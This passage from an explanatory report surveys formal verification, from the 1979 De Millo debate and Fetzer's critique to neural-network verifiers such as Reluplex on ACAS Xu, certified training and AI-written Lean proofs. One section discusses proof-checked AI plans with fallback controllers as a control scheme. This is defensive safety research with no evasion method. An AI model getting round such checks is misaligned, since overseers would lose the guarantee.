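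They also argued that specifications for real programs are long and peculiar. For instance, the payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates. Even a perfect proof depends on someone turning an informal wish into a formal statement, and no proof can cover that step. They feared that engineers who believed a program could not fail would leave out safeguards against failure.

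Leslie Lamport, who wrote a *Letter to the Editor* in reply, thought the paper contained excellent observations but reached the wrong conclusions. He later complained that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how a machine will behave only from experience. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in their field promised certainty about hardware. Fetzer replied that leading figures had promised it.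 He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to machines but isn't conclusive.

seL4's list of assumptions is close to what Fetzer meant by relative verification. His point is correct, but it applies to every calculation in engineering, and engineers still calculate whether a bridge will stand.

De Millo and colleagues were wrong about what was feasible. They predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size. They were also wrong that an unread proof is worthless, because the compiler tests found a large practical difference. But they were right that hardly anyone would read the proofs, and that specifications would be long and hard to get right. Forty years later Richard Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that a colleague of the editor who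 had chosen the paper for a book of classics still objected to its polemical tone. (He isn't the Lipton who wrote about interpretability.)

Mathematics now has proofs that nobody has read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5²) is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and a supercomputer ruled them all out in about two days by dividing them into groups.

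The proof took up about 200 terabytes. If each byte were a letter, a person reading day and night would need around 250,000 years to finish it. Other researchers later confirmed the result with a formally verified checker. Mathematicians can therefore be very confident of the answer, but they cannot explain why the limit is 7,825. In the terms of this report's first section, they can predict the outcome of every attempt at a colouring but lack functional transparency.

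### Bounds on the lamp network

Proofs about neural networks need the same ingredients. Take the staircase lamp again, with *y* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2 · ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). Suppose that someone replaces the two switches with sliders that can stop anywhere from 0 to 1. They cannot prove that the brightness *y* always stays between 0 and 1 by testing every position, because there are too many.

The simplest method works out a range for each unit separately. The sum *a* + *b* is between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output is too. The second unit's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The lowest possible *y* would then be 0 − 2 · 1 = −2, and the highest would be 2 − 2 · 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to be useful. For *y* to be −2, *a* + *b* would have to be 0 for the first unit and 2 for the second at the same time.

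A better method is to split the problem into two cases, using the formulas from the exact decision tree for this network:

- If *a* + *b* is at most 1, *y* = *a* + *b*, which is between 0 and 1.
- If *a* + *b* is more than 1, *y* = 2 − (*a* + *b*), which is also between 0 and 1.

This proves the property. But as with the exact trees, *n* units that are each either on or off can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

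A computer can often avoid splitting into cases by bounding a unit's output between two straight lines. Let *s* = *a* + *b*. When *s* is between 0 and 2, ReLU(*s* − 1) is at most *s*/2 and at least (*s* − 1)/2. Therefore *y* is at least *s* − 2 · *s*/2 = 0 and at most *s* − 2 · (*s* − 1)/2 = 1. The two lines give the exact range in one step. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the units' actual outputs add up, so verification programs try to find lines that give tight bounds and split into cases only when the bounds are still too loose.

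The proof does not show whether this is a good lamp. With both sliders halfway up, *y* is 1, so the lamp is at full brightness, but nobody specified what it should do at that setting.

### Aircraft, pictures and text

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that could prove properties of networks about ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle. It begins by solving the network's equations while ignoring some of the ReLUs, then corrects the ReLUs that the solution violates. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated corrections don't work.

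They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for the aircraft's hardware. Engineers trained 45 small networks, totaling a few megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network had 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

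One property was that the network never reports that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for dozens of the networks, over the ranges of distance and speed that the property covered. It also found counterexamples to other properties. One of these properties required a network that had just advised a weak left turn to repeat that advice or report no conflict if the aircraft were far apart vertically. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

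Reluplex took hours on some of these problems and could not solve a few. Later programs can solve nearly all the standard ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each. Researchers compare such programs in a yearly competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, and α,β-CROWN won for the fifth year in a row. It runs on graphics processors and automatically adjusts the slopes of lines like those used above for the lamp.

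Some of the competition's networks classify images and have millions of weights, one of them about 138 million. But the properties checked for large networks are modest. A typical one is that the network's answer for a particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. A network that gives every picture the same label would have this property, so proving it doesn't show that the network classifies pictures correctly.

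The verifiers are also less trustworthy than seL4's proof checker. Most are large, unverified programs that report a result without a proof that a small checker could confirm. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) describes bugs in three well-known verifiers, which researchers found by planting counterexamples in networks and checking whether the verifiers missed them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can also invalidate a result. A verifier may treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the numbers, so the network can give a different answer from the one the verifier proved.

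Language models are much larger than the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 weights each. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues verified that transformers with up to three layers would classify a short review the same way after small changes to the numbers representing one or two of its words. This is much narrower than proving a property of every conversation a chatbot might have.

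### No formula for a harmless answer

Even if a verifier could handle a trillion weights, its users would still need a precisely stated property to prove. The ACAS Xu properties were easy to write because the inputs were named quantities and the outputs were five possible pieces of advice. For a chatbot, the obvious property is that it never gives a harmful answer, but nobody can write "harmful" as a formula over sequences of tokens.

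A list of forbidden words would be precise, but it would block a history lesson about poison gas and allow harmful instructions that use other words. Harm also depends on things outside the text. A nurse and a person in despair can ask what dose of a medicine is fatal and get the same answer, with very different results.

Developers could instead train a second network to score answers for harm, and try to prove that the chatbot's answers always score below 0.1. That statement would be precise enough to prove, but someone would still have to show that the second network scores harm accurately. This is the informal step that De Millo and colleagues described, and it is much larger for a chatbot than for a kernel.

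In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach that combines a model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. The guarantee could limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out entirely.

One version of this idea doesn't require proving anything about the AI's weights. For example, an AI system that controls the switches in an electricity grid could propose a plan and attach a proof that, according to the equations for power flow, no line will overload. A small checker would verify the proof before anyone carried out the plan, and if the proof failed, a simpler controller would take over. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works, much as seL4's users don't need to know how the team found its proof.

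Andrew Dickson criticised such hopes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His objection is the same as Fetzer's, but applied to the world instead of the computer. He argued that a proof is about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need a model and measurements far more complete than anyone has. To prove that a new molecule won't hurt people, for example, you would need an accurate model of the human body.

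Supporters can answer that a model of the world doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious. For example, an engineer who doesn't know the exact strength of a cable can assume the lowest plausible value. This approach works for a power grid, where people know the equations and can list most of what might go wrong. It is much less convincing for a system that talks to people, because the model would have to include how they might react. Such a model would probably be trained on data, so people would have to trust a second opaque system to check the first.

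### Choosing what to build

Verification rarely succeeds on programs written without it in mind. The seL4 team designed their kernel and its proof together. They banned `goto` statements, calls through function pointers, and pointers to local variables. They also kept interrupts off while the kernel was running, except at a few chosen points, so that they didn't have to consider an interrupt at every moment. The team found that these restrictions often led to a better design.

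Some people who answered Byrnes's question about readable AI generalized from this kind of experience. They argued that engineers make a complex system secure by limiting how they build it, rather than building it by any method that works and trying to secure it afterwards. An arbitrary program from the internet might contain something like the Collatz loop, in which case nobody may be able to answer even a simple question about it. On this view, nobody should expect to prove billions of weights safe after training has produced them.

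Developers can restrict networks too. Certified training penalises a network when a verifier can't give tight bounds for its outputs. The resulting networks are much easier to verify but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best methods by 2024 could guarantee the right answer for a little over a third of the test pictures when each pixel could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Those networks classified only about 54% of the unaltered pictures correctly, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. The restrictions on seL4 did much less harm to its performance, since it was about as fast as comparable kernels.

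Another possibility is to understand a trained network first and use that understanding in the proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. A computer can measure a model's accuracy exactly by running it on every input, but this is already slow, and each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

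The researchers instead worked out how the models did the task. Roughly, the attention layer gave more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the model copied the number with the most weight to the output. The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy without trying every input. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed less computation but usually guaranteed a lower accuracy.

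They identified a serious obstacle to using the method on larger models. An explanation never accounts for a trained network exactly, so it leaves many small errors. These may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case unless someone can show that they do. In a deep network, the worst-case error grows at every layer until the guarantee is worthless. The error nodes in Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku would cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

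The work also gives researchers a way to test explanations. If an explanation of a circuit leaves out something important, a proof based on it will give a weak guarantee.

### Proofs that AI systems write

Proofs take a lot of work, which was one of the main arguments against verifying ordinary software. AI systems are now reducing that work, although their results depend heavily on the task and the language. VERINA, published in 2025, is a collection of 189 programming tasks in the proof language Lean, for which models must write code, specifications and proofs. The best model at the time wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and adequate specifications for 51%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs in one attempt.

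*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave models more than 12,000 tasks, each asking for a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of the benchmark's tasks were short, self-contained functions, so they didn't test whether a model could find invariants for a whole kernel. Models have improved a lot since then.

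By early 2026, people were trying to verify larger programs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described an experiment in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan then tested the new library on many random inputs. He found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a crash in code for reading archives, which nobody had verified, but no such errors in the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues had found much the same pattern in programs whose proofs people wrote.

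On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI Progress in Mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, the company said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A specialist who spent a week checking each manuscript would need almost 14 years to check them all. If the main result has a Lean proof, a computer can check the proof, and the specialist only has to make sure that the formal statement and its definitions match the manuscript's claim.

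That statement is only a few lines long for many theorems, but it can be thousands of lines long for software, and a company may be tempted to let an AI system write it too. De Millo and colleagues warned in 1979, when people did all the writing, that proving a program meets its specification has value only if the two come from independent sources. If one AI system misunderstands what a customer wants, it can write the mistake into both the program and the specification, and the proof will still succeed. CrowdStrike's automatic check failed for a similar reason.
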